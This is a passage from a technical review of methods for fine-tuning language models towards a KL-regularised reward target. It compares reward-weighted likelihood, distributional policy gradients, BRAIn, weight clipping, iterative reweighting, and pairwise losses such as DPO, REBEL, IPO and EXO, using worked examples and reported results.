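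In another of their experiments, training on common examples harmed performance on rarer ones. They pre-trained a transformer on several kinds of graph, then fine-tuned it on a mixture in which 90% of the graphs required one rule for choosing a path and 10% required the opposite rule. The prompt determined which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn. Coverage was best partway through fine-tuning, then got worse while the loss kept falling, as the model fit the majority rule more closely at the expense of the minority rule. Weighted fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss, so it could also make a model lose a good behaviour that only a few prompts in the dataset demonstrate.

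The reply is most plausible when the reference model already has the necessary skills but rarely combines them. *Primitives and Paths* separates coverage of complete solutions from coverage of the component skills, and one can test the skills by giving the model each step alone. A model that can do every step might learn to combine them from the prompts where it happened to succeed. If it can't do one of the steps, more prompts of the same kind are unlikely to help. A direct test would train the model on weighted responses and measure how much this raises the rate of good responses to prompts whose samples contained none. The theorems and graph experiments above don't show how large that increase would be for language models.

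## The case for repair: baselines, clipping and moving proposals

Some researchers accept that raw reward weights are noisy and that small samples miss important responses, but still think the weighted likelihood is worth repairing. They subtract a baseline from the weights, limit the largest weights, or sample from a model that is closer to the target.

### Distributional policy gradients

This line of work began with Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. They wanted to train a language model to match a distribution known only up to its normalising constant, $P(y)=Z\pi^*(y)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ is one such $P$. They considered drawing exact samples from the target by rejection and fine-tuning on them. Supervised training of this kind is stable and can reuse its data, but rejection sampling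 works only under restrictive conditions. Their alternative, the distributional policy gradient (DPG), takes samples from a proposal $q$ and follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

With $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, this is the weighted-likelihood gradient from earlier sections, multiplied by $Z$. In the on-policy version, $q$ is the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$. The weight is then proportional to $\pi^*/\pi_\theta$, so the weights become more equal as the model approaches the target. However, the sampling distribution changes with every update, a problem that ordinary policy gradient methods share and that led to the development of PPO.

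The off-policy version keeps $q$ frozen. As a compromise, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, keep $q$ until the trained model appears to be closer to the target, then replace $q with that model. They test this by comparing estimates of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q)$. Both are averages over $\pi^*$, so the estimates also need importance sampling and are least reliable when the target is far from $q$.

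Their framework, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), also allows targets that no score for individual responses can express, such as having half of a model's biographies mention women. The target is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(y))$, where each $\phi_i$ detects a feature and the developer adjusts the $\lambda_i$ until the features appear at the desired rates. *disco* (2023), which describes a software toolkit for these methods, mentions a later version, f-DPG, that can minimise other divergences, including reverse KL.

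### Subtracting a baseline

All the weights in DPG are positive, so every sampled response contributes a push towards higher probability. A bad response loses probability only if the others gain more. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, borrowed the standard remedy from reinforcement learning, which is to subtract a baseline. Leaving out a constant factor of $Z$, their gradient is

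$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{q(y)}-\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The second ratio is the policy ratio. The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the subtracted term averages to $\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)$, which is zero since probabilities always sum to one.

The baseline does change the variance. Once the model reaches the target, the two ratios are equal for every response, so every term in the gradient is zero and there is no noise. Without the baseline, the terms at that point cancel only on average.

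The baseline helps much less at the start of training. When $q$ and $\pi_\theta$ both equal the reference model, it changes each weight from $w$ to $w-1$, and the mean square of the weights falls from $1+\chi^2$ to $\chi^2$. In the four-response example, this is a 25% reduction at $\beta=1$ (from 4.0 to 3.0) but only about 2% at $\beta=0.5$ (from 48.6 to 47.6), where subtracting 1 makes little difference to a weight of 69.

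Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten text-control tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. They measured gradient variance on two tasks, with three random seeds each, and it was lower with the baseline on both. One of these two tasks required the generated texts to contain the word "amazing", which the original model produces in about one text in 10,000. With the baseline, the model needed about a million samples before half its texts contained the word when the batch size was 256, and four million when it was 2,048. Without the baseline, training with batches of 256 never reached that share.

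This is a distant target, since conditioning on an event of probability 1/10,000 gives a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the original distribution. But the task has no prompts, so all one million samples help to fit a single distribution. A developer aligning a chatbot has a separate target for every prompt and can draw only a few samples for each.

### BRAIn

Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIN*, tried to explain why these methods remained obscure in RLHF while DPO became popular. They blame gradient variance, which they consider too high even with Korbak and colleagues' baseline. Their own method, Bayesian Reward-conditioned Amortized Inference (BRAIn), self-normalises both the weights and the baseline. For $n$ responses to a prompt from a proposal $q$, define

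$$\alpha_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\exp(r(x,y_i)/\beta)}{q(y_i\mid x)},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}$$

and divide each by its sum over the sample to get $\hat\alpha_i$ and $\hat\rho_i$. (Pandey and colleagues write $\hat\beta_i$ for $\hat\rho_i$, but it has nothing to do with the temperature.) The update is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat\alpha_i-\hat\rho_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

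If the proposal and the trained model both start as the reference model, $\hat\alpha_i$ is the normalised exponentiated reward and $\hat\rho_i$ is $1/n$. At $\beta=1$, four responses with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4 then have weights of about −0.23, −0.21, −0.14 and 0.58, so only the best response gets a positive weight.

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the developer samples some prompts, draws $n$ responses to each from $q$, and stores their rewards, their probabilities under $q$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the weights $\hat\alpha_i$. The developer adds these to the data from earlier rounds, then trains the model for $k$ gradient steps on batches from the combined data, recomputing $\hat\rho_i$ at each step because it depends on the current model. The current model then becomes the new $q$. The experiments used 40 rounds of 250 steps, with 32 responses per prompt.

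Du and colleagues objected to negative weights because a loss with a fixed negative weight has no lower limit. *BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this problem occurs in practice, and that unclipped updates collapse when developers reuse each batch for several passes. BRAIn's negative weights are safer because they aren't fixed. As a bad response becomes less likely, its $\hat\rho_i$ falls, and its weight reaches zero once $\hat\rho_i$ equals $\hat\alpha_i$.

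### Why BRAIn's minimum is the target

Self-normalisation normally introduces a bias, and the plain self-normalised loss has its minimum at $p_N$, the soft best-of-$N$ distribution. BRAIn normalises twice, so one might expect a larger bias, but its loss has its minimum at $\pi^*$ itself. Pandey and colleagues prove this by showing that the update is an unbiased estimate of the downhill gradient of

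$$D_n=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim q}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n\hat\alpha_i\log\frac{\hat\alpha_i}{\hat\rho_i}\right]$$

The sum is a KL divergence between two distributions over the $n$ sampled responses. The gradient of $\log\hat\rho_i$ is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ minus the $\hat\rho$-weighted average of such gradients over the sample. Averaging these differences with weights $\hat\alpha_i$ gives the BRAIn update.

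If $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$, then $\alpha_i=Z\rho_i$ for every response. Normalising removes $Z$, so $\hat\alpha_i=\hat\rho_i$ in every sample and $D_n$ is zero. Conversely, if $\pi_\theta$ gives one response too little probability, it must give another too much. A sample with one copy of the first and $n-1$ copies of the second has $\hat\alpha\ne\hat\rho$, so $D_n$ is positive. The proof requires $n\ge2$ and a proposal that can produce every response the model can.

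The plain loss fits each response's share of the sample, which is biased. BRAIn only compares responses within the sample, so its loss is zero when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_j\mid x)}$$

for every pair. At the target this is true for any sample of any size.

In the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, with four responses sampled at a time from the reference model, a flexible model trained with the plain loss ends up giving D 3.9% of the time, compared with the correct 69% under BRAIn's loss. The first update is the same on average because the subtracted term has an expected value of zero at that point, but BRAIn's updates continue after the plain loss has reached its minimum.

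This removes the bias from small samples, but it doesn't solve the coverage problem. Most samples of four don't contain D, so they provide no direct information about how likely D should be. The loss also doesn't change if the model lowers the probabilities of all the sampled responses by the same factor, so a finite dataset leaves the probability of everything else undetermined.

### The BRAIn experiments

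Pandey and colleagues tested BRAIn on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) conversations, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for the conversations. They compared it with ordinary DPO on human preferences, DPO on the reference model's own samples with the reward model picking the winners, and rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), which first selects samples to resemble the target. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat the dataset's own answer, as judged by the reward model used in training or by Mixtral, a separate language model.

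| Task and judge | DPO | DPO, own samples | RSO | BRAIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, training reward | 54.6 | 87.4 | 84.6 | 95.4 |
| HH, Mixtral | 67.0 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 74.4 |
| TL;DR, training reward | 86.7 | 90.9 | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| TL;DR, Mixtral | 60.3 | 60.6 | 60.4 | 64.7 |

BRAIn leads in every row by more than the margins of error. The Mixtral rows are more informative, because BRAIn trained on the other judge's scores. GPT-4 also compared BRAIn directly with DPO on 500 examples per task. BRAIn won 44% and lost 21% on the conversations, but the summaries were closer, where it won 42% and lost 38%.

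Removing the baseline cut the win rate, measured by the training reward model, from 95.2% to 61.1% on TL;DR and from 95.4% to 58.3% on the conversations. A baseline without self-normalisation was hardly better than none, at 61.4% and 59.1%. Pandey and colleagues take these results as support for their diagnosis of high variance.

The ablation may be measuring something else as well. They set $\beta=1$ and averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of each response. If all the log-probabilities in the weights are averages of this kind, then for responses of $T$ tokens the loss reaches its minimum when

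$$\frac1T\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\text{constant}$$

That is the target for a temperature of $\beta/T$, which is 0.025 for a 40-token summary. Without the baseline, a round on reference samples can move the model only as far as soft best-of-32 at $\beta=1$. So removing the baseline also reduces how far each round can move the model, and the drop of more than 30 points probably reflects both effects.

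Another set of experiments on the conversations changed DPO into BRAIn one step at a time. With only two responses and all the weight on the better one, BRAIn's loss is exactly DPO's. Replacing the all-or-nothing weights with exponentiated rewards raised the Mixtral win rate from 66.7% to 69.3%. Comparing all 32 responses at once instead of in pairs raised it to 73.9%, and updating the proposal raised it to 74.4%. This last gain is within the margin of error, although it was 2.1 points when measured with the training reward model. Most of BRAIn's advantage over DPO here came from better use of samples from the original model.

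The win rate stopped improving after about eight responses per prompt. That fits a loss whose minimum doesn't depend on the sample size, though a win rate near 95% also has little room to rise.

### Clipping and flattening the weights

A cruder way to reduce variance is to limit the weights themselves, but this changes the target. Suppose a developer caps every reward weight at $c$. The weighted likelihood then fits

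$$\pi_c(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\min\{w(x,y),\,c\}$$

which is the exact target for a reward with a ceiling of $\beta\log(cZ)$. Responses above the ceiling keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, however much their true rewards differ.

Flattening raises each weight to a power $a$ between 0 and 1. Since $\exp(r/\beta)^a=\exp(ar/\beta)$, this is the same as replacing the temperature $\beta$ with $\beta/a$. The next table shows the effect of each in the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, with the second moment calculated after rescaling the new weights to average 1.

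| Weights | Probability of D | Mean reward | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 69% | 3.32 | 48.6 |
| Capped at 10 | 25% | 2.31 | 8.0 |
| Raised to the power 0.61 | 26% | 2.12 | 8.0 |
| Raised to the power 0.5 | 17% | 1.78 | 4.0 |

Both methods lower the variance but bias the result towards the reference model. For the same second moment, capping gives a higher mean reward in this example because it only affects D, while flattening also reduces the preference for C over A and B. But flattening is easier to interpret, because the result is still an exact optimum of the original objective with a stronger KL penalty. A developer who intends to flatten the weights might as well choose a larger $\beta$ from the start.

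Zhou and colleagues drop the exponential altogether. Their target is

$$H(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)\,\big(1+\delta A(x,y)\big)$$

where $q$ is the model that produced the samples, $\delta<1$, and $A$ is the reward minus its average, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The weights average exactly 1 without any normalising constant, and their second moment is always below 2. This keeps the variance very low, but no response can become more than twice as likely in one step. If a model is right once in 10,000 tries, it would take at least 13 such steps to reach a success rate of one half.

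Developers also clip policy ratios to control variance. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips them in a penalty that keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers close to those of the reference model. The penalty's gradient is a difference of self-normalised weights, much like BRAIn's, but restricted to correct answers. The clipped ratios are for whole responses, so small differences between the models at each token add up. A consistent drift of 0.01 nats per token changes the ratio for a 200-token response by a factor of 7.4. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, for example, most ratios would soon be clipped to one of the limits, and the weights would do little to correct for samples from an older model.

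### Reaching a distant target in steps

Moving the proposal reduces variance without changing the final target, at least in principle. Because exponentials multiply, a developer can divide the exponent into $k$ equal parts:

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{k\beta}\Big),\qquad \pi_0=\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

At each step, the developer draws responses from the latest model, weights them mildly and fits the next model to the weighted responses. After $k$ steps, the weighting factors multiply to $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $\pi_k=\pi^*$.

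For normally distributed rewards, each step raises the mean by $\sigma^2/(k\beta)$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The second moment of each step's weights is therefore $\exp(\sigma^2/(k^2\beta^2))$. The table uses $\sigma/\beta=4$, the hardest case from the discussion of variance, and assumes an exact fit at every step.

| Steps | σ/β per step | Second moment per step | Total responses per prompt for 100 effective samples at each step |
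|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.9 million | 890 million |
| 2 | 2 | 55 | 10,900 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.7 | 1,090 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 940 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1,030 |

Four steps cut the total number of responses by a factor of about 800,000. The total is smallest with about $\sqrt2\,\sigma/\beta$ steps, and it then grows in proportion to $\sigma/\beta$ instead of exponentially in $(\sigma/\beta)^2$.

Steps help with coverage for the same reason. The reference model gives a response at least $4\sigma$ above its mean once in 31,600 draws. After one step the rate is one in 740, after two it is one in 44, and after three it is one in 6. But the early samples contain almost none of these responses, so the model can only make them more likely by generalising from responses that are somewhat better than average. Assuming an exact fit means assuming that the model generalises in this way.

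### When the refitting is inexact

A real fit uses a finite sample, a limited number of gradient steps and a model that can't represent every distribution. Even with unlimited training, plain self-normalised weights fit $p_N$ instead of the intended $\pi_t$. With normal rewards and four responses per prompt, the first of four steps raises reward by at most $0.75\sigma$ instead of $1\sigma$. Extra steps can recover the lost reward, but the number of steps then no longer determines which $\beta$ the result corresponds to.

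For the bounded target above, Zhou and colleagues prove that the total gain in average reward is at least the sum of the gains that exact steps would guarantee, minus the sum of the fitting errors. They measure each error in total variation, the amount of probability the fit misplaces. Suppose that answers are right or wrong, the current success rate is 10% and $\delta=0.5$. An exact step raises the success rate to 15%, but if the fit misplaces 5% of the probability, the guaranteed gain is zero. In *Listwise Policy Optimization*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound for exponential weights, in which the gain is at least what an exact step would guarantee, minus a term proportional to the fitting error.

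Zhou and colleagues also measured how well an update based on a small sample carries over to new responses. They took 128 mathematics prompts and drew 64 responses to each from three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used 16 responses per prompt to calculate an update with exponential weights at $\beta=1$, then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting changes in log-probability and the reward weights, which indicate whether each response should become more or less likely. The similarity was about nine times lower on the other 48 responses than on the 16 used for the update.

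So about 89% of the apparent agreement was specific to the sampled responses. The rest was real, since it was 2.6 to 3.9 times the threshold they set by shuffling rewards within prompts. This is evidence of how quickly noise in the weights becomes harmful, and it suggests that a model trained for several passes over 16 responses per prompt would mostly memorise them. But it comes from a single update on 128 prompts. With many thousands of prompts, more of the sample-specific part should cancel out.

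GDC and BRAIn avoid accumulating errors by keeping $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the numerator of the weight. Dividing by $q$ corrects for whatever the current proposal is, so a bad fit in round 3 doesn't change the target in round 4. But the weight now contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}/q$ for a whole response. Suppose that fitting adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats to the log-probability of each token. Over 200 tokens the variance of the total error is 2, which multiplies the weight's second moment by $e^2\approx7.4$ if the total is roughly normal. With errors of 0.2 nats, the factor is $e^8\approx3{,}000$.

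A developer who updates the proposal distribution can either weight samples by reward alone and let the target distribution drift, or correct for the drift and bring back much of the variance. Pandey and colleagues average log-probabilities over tokens, which makes the importance ratios manageable but also changes the target.

### Is repeated reweighting still free of reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning researchers used this procedure long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Relative entropy policy search (Peters and colleagues, 2010) maximises reward subject to a cap on the KL divergence from the previous policy. Its solution is the previous policy multiplied by an exponentiated reward. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2018) alternates between weighting sampled actions by their exponentiated value and fitting a new policy to them by weighted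 maximum likelihood.

Repeated filtering with fine-tuning has the same structure. The developer generates responses, keeps those that pass a threshold, fine-tunes on them and starts again, so the weights are 1 or 0. Zhang and Ba relate this to exponential weights by showing that, as the temperature goes to zero, the $m$ best of $N$ responses each get a weight of $N/m$ and the rest get zero. For right-or-wrong answers, one exact round would produce a model that is always right on any prompt it can solve. Further rounds help only because the fits are inexact and some prompts had no right answers in their samples.

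Repetition without a planned stopping point also changes the objective. Qu and colleagues show that $t$ exact steps at temperature $\beta$ lead to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(tr/\beta)$, up to normalisation. This is the target for a temperature of $\beta/t$, so the number of rounds now controls the effective temperature. As $t$ goes to infinity, the distribution collapses, which the KL penalty was supposed to prevent.

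Much of the 2026 work that weights a model's own samples by exponentiated reward is presented as reinforcement learning. Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO) draws a group of responses from the current model, sets a target proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the group, and fits the model to it. In the forward KL version, each weight is a difference of the same kind as in BRAIn. Qu and colleagues tested LPO on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry problems with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and report that it consistently beat policy gradient methods with matching temperatures. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) also describes updates that exponentially reweight the previous model, but the model is fitted by regression on log-probabilities.

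The f-GRPO method (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026, *f-GRPO & Beyond*) combines exponential weights with a cut-off. Above-average responses get positive weights based on $\exp(r)$, and below-average responses get negative weights based on $\exp(-r)$. Haldar and colleagues call this truncated importance sampling and describe the method as on-policy reinforcement learning. They prove that, with suitable settings and unlimited samples, each exact update removes all below-average responses, so repeated updates end at the maximum reward for any $\beta$.

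The gains were modest in practice. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on one mathematics dataset, GRPO scored 60.6% on a 500-problem test and the six versions of f-GRPO scored 61.2% to 61.9%. On safety training with a learned reward model, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 38 out of 100 with GRPO and 37 to 55 with f-GRPO, depending on the version. Related methods that learned directly from preference data scored 51 to 66.

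Ordinary policy gradients are also approximate reweighting. Qu and colleagues prove that, at the moment of sampling, the usual policy gradient for a group of responses is exactly the gradient of a reverse KL divergence to a target with exponentiated rewards. The overlap is even greater for right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose one of eight answers is right. GRPO and BRAIn both give the right answer a positive weight and the other seven equal negative weights, and the weights sum to zero. The right answer's weight is therefore seven times the size of each wrong answer's in both methods, so their first updates for that prompt differ only in size, apart from how they treat response length. The methods diverge on later passes over the same sample, when BRAIn's weights shrink as the model approaches its target.

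If reinforcement learning means improving a model by trial and error on its own scored outputs, repeated reweighting counts as reinforcement learning from the first round in which the model generates its own training data. One can still argue that the method is RL-free because each round is a likelihood fit to a fixed target, with no critic and no reward to maximise inside the loop.

The practical reason to avoid reinforcement learning was that a developer could generate and score the responses just once. Four steps keep most of that convenience, and BRAIn's 40 rounds for 10,000 updates keep some of it. LPO generates new responses at every iteration, and Qu and colleagues say its training pipeline is identical to that of standard group-based reinforcement learning.

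## The case for dropping the weights: preference and regression losses

The repairs in the previous section keep the exponentiated rewards and try to limit the variance they cause. A more popular group of methods starts from the same formula for $\pi^*$ but leaves $\exp(r/\beta)$ out of the loss. These methods compare two responses to the same prompt and train the model to give them the same relative probabilities as $\pi^*$ does.

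### Solving the formula for the reward

Taking logarithms of the closed form and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$$

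In the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, D and C have reward weights of about 69 and 1.27. The log of their ratio is 4, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 2, which is the difference between their rewards of 4 and 2.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, substitute the right-hand side into it and replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training. With $h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the DPO loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

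$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(h_\theta(x,y_l)-h_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big)$$

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the language model's own log ratio in place of the reward. Training needs no separate reward model and generates no text.

Each pair's gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with both terms scaled by the same multiplier between 0 and $\beta$. The multiplier starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. No pair can therefore dominate a batch the way a response with a reward weight of 69 can. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate if the multiplier doesn't shrink.

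### Fitting log ratios to reward differences

A developer who already has a reward model can fit the difference equation directly, by squared error:

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) use this loss in rounds, with the latest model as the reference each time. They show that a model with zero error on every possible pair exactly matches that round's target. As with repeated reweighting, further rounds at the same $\beta$ lower the effective temperature. In their experiments, REBEL matched or beat PPO and DPO at summarising Reddit posts.

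In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) apply the same loss to a fixed dataset. They prove that minimising it is equivalent to solving the KL-regularised objective if the dataset is diverse enough. The developer can calculate all the rewards beforehand, so training is nearly as simple as in DPO.

Rewards enter the squared loss linearly. At the start of training, the pair D and A, whose rewards differ by 4, has four times the effect of the pair B and A, whose rewards differ by 1. Weighted likelihood at $\beta=0.5$, by contrast, gives D about 400 times as much weight as B.

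Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also uses a squared loss, but on preference labels. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains, it sets the same target for every labelled pair, a log ratio difference of $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.5$, fitting a single label means multiplying the winner's odds against the loser by $e\approx2.7$, whether the pair is D and A or B and A. The exact target multiplies those odds by about 3,000 for D and A and 7.4 for B and A. The targets differ because IPO replaces the reward in the KL-regularised objective with the probability of winning a comparison.

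The pairing is essential for avoiding the exponentials. Some methods for training reasoning models, such as A\*-PO and OAPL, fit each response's log ratio separately, and then $\log Z$ doesn't cancel. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) writes out their estimate of it,

$$\beta\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\exp(r(x,y_j)/\beta)\Big)$$

which depends on rare high rewards just as the weights do. In the example at $\beta=0.5$, the true $Z$ is 42.9. A sample without D, but with A, B and C in their usual proportions, gives 13.2. The loss then has its minimum where A, B and C together have 99% of the probability, which leaves D with 1%, as in the reference model.

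### What replaces the exponentiated rewards

Weighted likelihood needs the weight $\exp(r/\beta)$ to convert an average under the target into an average under the reference model. The pairwise losses use an equation that holds for each pair separately, wherever the pair came from, so they don't need to estimate such an average. A developer can add a response written by a person without knowing how likely any model was to produce it, whereas importance sampling would need that probability.

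DPO has to infer the size of the reward difference between two responses from how often annotators prefer one to the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins 73% of comparisons when the difference is 1, 98.2% when it is 4, and 99.97% when it is 8, so large differences are hard to tell apart. If annotators compare one pair $k$ times and the true difference is $d$, the variance of the estimated difference is about $(2+e^d+e^{-d})/k$. A standard error of 0.5 therefore requires about 20 comparisons at $d=1$, 230 at $d=4$ and 12,000 at $d=8$.

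The number of labels needed therefore grows exponentially with the reward difference, though that difference is not divided by $\beta$. Comparisons with intermediate responses reduce this number, and so does a network's ability to learn from similar pairs. Reweighting has the same problem if its reward model was trained on comparisons. A smaller $\beta$ still amplifies errors in the reward. An error of 0.5 in a reward difference changes the relative probability of two responses by a factor of $e$ at $\beta=0.5$ and by $e^5\approx150$ at $\beta=0.1$.

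More labels don't help if the preferences don't fit a single score. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from those due to limited data and limited model capacity. Suppose annotators prefer the first of three responses to the second 73% of the time, and the second to the third 73% of the time. Each 73% corresponds to a score difference of 1, so the first response should score 2 higher than the third and be preferred to it 88% of the time. If the true figure is only 73%, no scores fit all three comparisons, even though the ranking is consistent. A larger network can't fix this. Reward models that give each response one score have the same limitation, so it isn't a reason to prefer reweighting to DPO.

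Both pairwise losses also leave out how much probability the two responses should have in total. As with BRAIn's loss, halving the probabilities of both responses doesn't change either loss. Wills and colleagues prove that a low DPO loss guarantees that the model usually raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, but they note that both probabilities may still fall.

### Which KL divergence DPO minimises

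In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues argue that DPO fits the model in the wrong direction. They first extend DPO to $K$ reference responses with known rewards. Using the self-normalised reward weights $\hat w_i$ and BRAIn's self-normalised policy ratios $\hat\rho_i$, with the reference model as the proposal, the extended loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^K\hat w_i\log\hat\rho_i$$

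This loss is the same as BRAIn's except for a term that doesn't depend on the model, so it reduces to DPO in the same way, differing only in where $\beta$ appears. As $K$ goes to infinity, its gradient becomes that of forward KL, which weighted likelihood also minimises, whereas reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. If the model can't represent the target exactly, Ji and colleagues expect minimising forward KL to spread probability over mediocre responses between the target's peaks.

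Their alternative, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), swaps the two sets of weights:

$$\sum_{i=1}^K\hat\rho_i\log\frac{\hat\rho_i}{\hat w_i}$$

As $K$ grows, the gradient of this loss approaches that of reverse KL, and hence the direction of the reinforcement learning update. But EXO still uses importance weights, with exponentiated rewards inside the logarithm and policy ratios outside it. As the model approaches the target, the policy ratios become as uneven as the reward weights.

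Ji and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives the percentage of outputs that beat the summary preferred in the dataset. "Best of 128" means choosing the best of 128 samples from the starting model.

| Method | Trained on | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preferences | 23.7 | 30.5 |
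| EXO | Preferences | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| Extended DPO | Rewards | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| EXO | Rewards | 76.4 | 64.0 |
| PPO | Rewards | 58.3 | 52.0 |
| Best of 128 | Rewards | 75.8 | 60.0 |

The rows trained on rewards test the argument more directly, because the first two rows differ in more than the direction of KL. To learn from preferences, EXO has to replace the all-or-nothing label with probabilities of $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, since reverse KL would otherwise be infinite. This also gives each pair a finite target, whereas DPO pushes the log ratio towards infinity.

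Concentrating on high-scoring responses also raises a model's win rate, whether or not the model matches $\pi^*$. A second experiment addresses this by plotting reward against KL divergence from the reference model, for a GPT-2 model that continues film reviews with positive sentiment. EXO achieved higher reward at the same divergence. Extended DPO improved with four responses per prompt but got worse with eight, which Ji and colleagues attribute to forward KL. This is reasonable evidence against forward KL for models of that size, and therefore against weighted likelihood as much as extended DPO. The implications for ordinary DPO are less clear, because the theorem requires many responses per prompt and DPO has two.

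### Responses outside the preference data

Suppose a dataset contains comparisons among A, B and C but none with D. An exact fit determines the relative probabilities of A, B and C, but the squared loss is zero whether D's probability is 0%, 17% or 99%. Weighted likelihood would wrongly give D no probability, but this error can't favour a response that nobody has scored. With the pairwise losses, the probability of unseen responses depends on how the network generalises, and some of those responses will be much worse than D.

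*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises both DPO and IPO for keeping the ratio between two responses' probabilities near its reference value without keeping either probability near its own reference value. Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which each response appears in only one pair, and a model flexible enough to set every response's probability separately. They show that any model that gives the rejected responses zero probability and the chosen ones some positive probability, however small, then minimises the DPO loss. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to responses that never appear in the data. Changing $\beta$ affects how quickly training reaches these solutions but doesn't change the set of solutions.

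A squared loss avoids the infinite log ratios but still doesn't constrain the probabilities of unseen responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a model can minimise the IPO loss exactly and still have a KL-regularised objective of minus infinity. In the counterexample, the reference model produces only two responses, so any probability on a third makes the KL divergence infinite. Real reference models give every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, though possibly large.

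Dropping the weights removes the variance caused by how often a response happens to appear in the sample, but it leaves the coverage problem in place. With 100 reference responses at $\beta=0.5$, the share that self-normalised weights give D depends on how many times D appears. A flexible model that fits the reward differences between all pairs gives D the correct 69% whether it appears once or several times, because one copy is enough to determine its relative probability. If D is missing, neither method has any information about it.

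If the network can't fit every pair, some of the variance problem returns as error in the fitted rewards. Only 2% of random pairs from the reference model include D, so a poor fit on those pairs hardly affects the average loss, but D makes up 69% of the target. In general, even though the reward weights no longer multiply the training loss, the mean squared error in the fitted rewards can be up to *w* times as large under the target as under the reference model, where *w* is the largest reward weight (69 here).

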